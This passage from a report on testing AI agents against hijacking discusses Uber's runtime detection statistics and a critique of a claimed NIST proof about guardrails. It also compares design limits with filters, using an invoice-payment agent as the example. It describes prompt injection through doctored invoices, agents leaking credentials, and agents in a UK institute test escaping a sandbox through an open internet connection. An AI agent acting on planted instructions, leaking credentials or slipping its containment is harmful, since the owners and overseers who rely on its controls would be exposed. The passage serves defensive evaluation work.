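Attacks are far rarer in real use than in the benchmark, where they make up 14% of tasks, so false alarms make up a larger share of the alerts. Of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts, 34% were real problems, 49% were false alarms, and 17% were harmless and came mostly from Uber's own security teams and penetration testers. The researchers add that many of the false alarms were cautious referrals of complicated but innocent sessions. They give no detection rate for real use, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed.

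Monitoring revealed that employees' agents had accidentally sent hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials outside the company, which a hijacking test would probably have missed. Credentials had often already left by the time an alert arrived, so Uber added a check that blocks them before they reach the agent. The check flagged 212 pieces of text as credentials and was right about 206.

The invoice company would face the same timing problem. An hourly check could stop a bad payment only if the accountant waited at least an hour before approving drafts. The detector also needs testing before it goes live and after it changes. Li and colleagues rerun their benchmark before they update the detector's models or prompts, and a separate program generates new attacks in a sandbox to find ones the detector misses.

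### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against prompts written to defeat it. NIST argued that organisations should monitor and update their AI systems continuously instead of treating security as something they can finish before release. The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which a peer-reviewed journal published in May 2026. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some true statements unprovable.

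Vassilev imagines an organisation with a policy that forbids certain prompts. A "checker" verifies proofs of statements about those prompts, and the term covers filters, monitoring and approval steps. Prompts can be of any length, and computing power is unlimited. The proof then has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless text to the front.
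2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some *x*, then outputs that *x*. The only part of this program that depends on *n* is the number itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
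4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that no program under a million bits can output. This is impossible, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

The proof shows that there are truths about forbidden prompts that no checker can establish, but these truths concern the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow. For example, the four steps apply to a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "mango", yet a very short program can enforce that policy without mistakes. The search in step three even depends on being able to list the forbidden prompts.

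A second theorem uses the same kind of statement to cover real models, which limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev also argues, more simply and more convincingly, that these limits are so large that nobody could test every prompt that fits. Even 100 lower-case letters can form about 10^141 strings. Human language also gives an attacker endless ways to disguise a request, so a finite list of rules is likely to miss some of them.

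Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a result that applies more directly to filters. If a model can output any finite string, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition, but a ban on all programs that would ever do harm when run does not, because no algorithm can always predict what a program will eventually do. When no algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes.

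A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. They also stress that a perfect filter exists in principle if outputs have a maximum length, though nobody may know how to build it. But a low average error is not enough against an attacker, who chooses the inputs and can look for ones that the filter gets wrong.

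Passing a one-time test supports releasing an agent now, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent unexamined afterwards. The test covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and attackers have unlimited time to find others if the agent's defences never change. This reasoning doesn't depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

Testing is useful even though no fixed set of defences stops every attack. An agent that attackers can hijack once in 10,000 attempts and one that they can hijack every second time both lack universal robustness, and a company needs a test to find out which it has. NIST's own response puts testing first. It calls for constant red teaming, updates against each newly discovered attack, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers can devote to them. Adaptive tests can estimate those resources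 by measuring how many attempts and how much computing power a successful attack takes.

The proof isn't a reason to prefer monitoring, because Vassilev counts monitors as checkers too. The better reason is that an attack discovered after release can still reach an agent that nobody updates.

### Can design limits do most of the work?

Design limits restrict what an agent can do and where its data can go, whatever text it reads. The strongest case for relying on them comes from another result by Amer and colleagues. A program that can see and stop every action before it happens can enforce a ban on named actions perfectly, blocking every forbidden action without blocking any permitted ones. The researchers conclude that this favours controlling an agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them.

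If the payment tool accepts only the account on the supplier record, an attacker cannot redirect a payment to another account, however they word the invoice. The rule still applies if the company changes the model, but a measured attack success rate may not. Defences that restricted actions did better than filters against attackers who adapted. On this view, the company should design the agent as if the attacker already controlled the model, and treat hijacking tests as a secondary check.

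The guarantee holds only if somebody names the forbidden actions correctly and the control can detect and stop every one of them. A configuration mistake can break these conditions even when the design looks sound. In the UK institute's test of July 2026, for example, the sandbox held, but the agents got out through an open internet connection. The invoice company's rule might cover single payments but not batch uploads, or a developer might turn it off to clear a backlog and forget to turn it back on.

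Testers can check such a limit without involving the model by using the agent's login to request a forbidden payment through every available route. Ordinary code usually responds the same way each time, so a few attempts per route can be enough, whereas testing a language model would take hundreds. The company should repeat these checks when it retests the agent after a change.

Even a limit that works perfectly still allows harm through permitted actions. Amer and colleagues give the example of a program that only writes files but can do harm through what it writes. A doctored invoice could make the agent draft a payment to the right supplier for ten times the right amount, or copy private information into the payment reference. To block the inflated amount, the payment tool would need a purchase order to compare it with, and many small purchases don't have one. Detection may miss these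 attacks too. Uber's system caught only one of the five benchmark attacks that abused permissions, though five is a very small sample.

The case for design limits is strongest for actions that the company can name in advance and never wants, such as paying an unknown account. The company should build those limits before it puts much effort into making the model harder to fool. Testers then have to confirm that the limits hold and measure what an attacker can still achieve within them.

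### The methods compared

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | What it misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment security evaluation | Can an attacker turn this agent against its owner? | A copy of the whole agent, a threat model, and attacks that testers revise | Attacks that nobody tried, and the effects of later changes | Before release and after changes |
| Test of hacking ability | Can this model carry out or assist cyberattacks? | Access to the model and safe targets to attack | Whether someone can hijack an agent built on the model | Before the developer releases the model |
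| Test of a security agent | Does this agent get security work right? | Realistic company data with known answers | Instructions that an attacker hides in the data | Before giving an agent security work |
| Test of a protective product | How much protection does the product add? | Attacks that work without the product, and harmless work that looks risky | How the product performs with other models and agents | Before buying or replacing the product |
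| Penetration test | Can someone break into the software and servers around the agent? | Skilled testers and an agreed scope | Hijacking through text, unless the scope includes it | Before launch, then at intervals |
| Design limits | Which actions can the agent never take, whatever it reads? | A list of forbidden actions and control of every route to them | Harm through permitted actions, and configuration mistakes | From the design stage onwards |
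| Detection while the agent runs | Is something going wrong now? | Records of requests and actions, and people to examine alerts | Attacks that look normal, and harm done before the alert | From release onwards |
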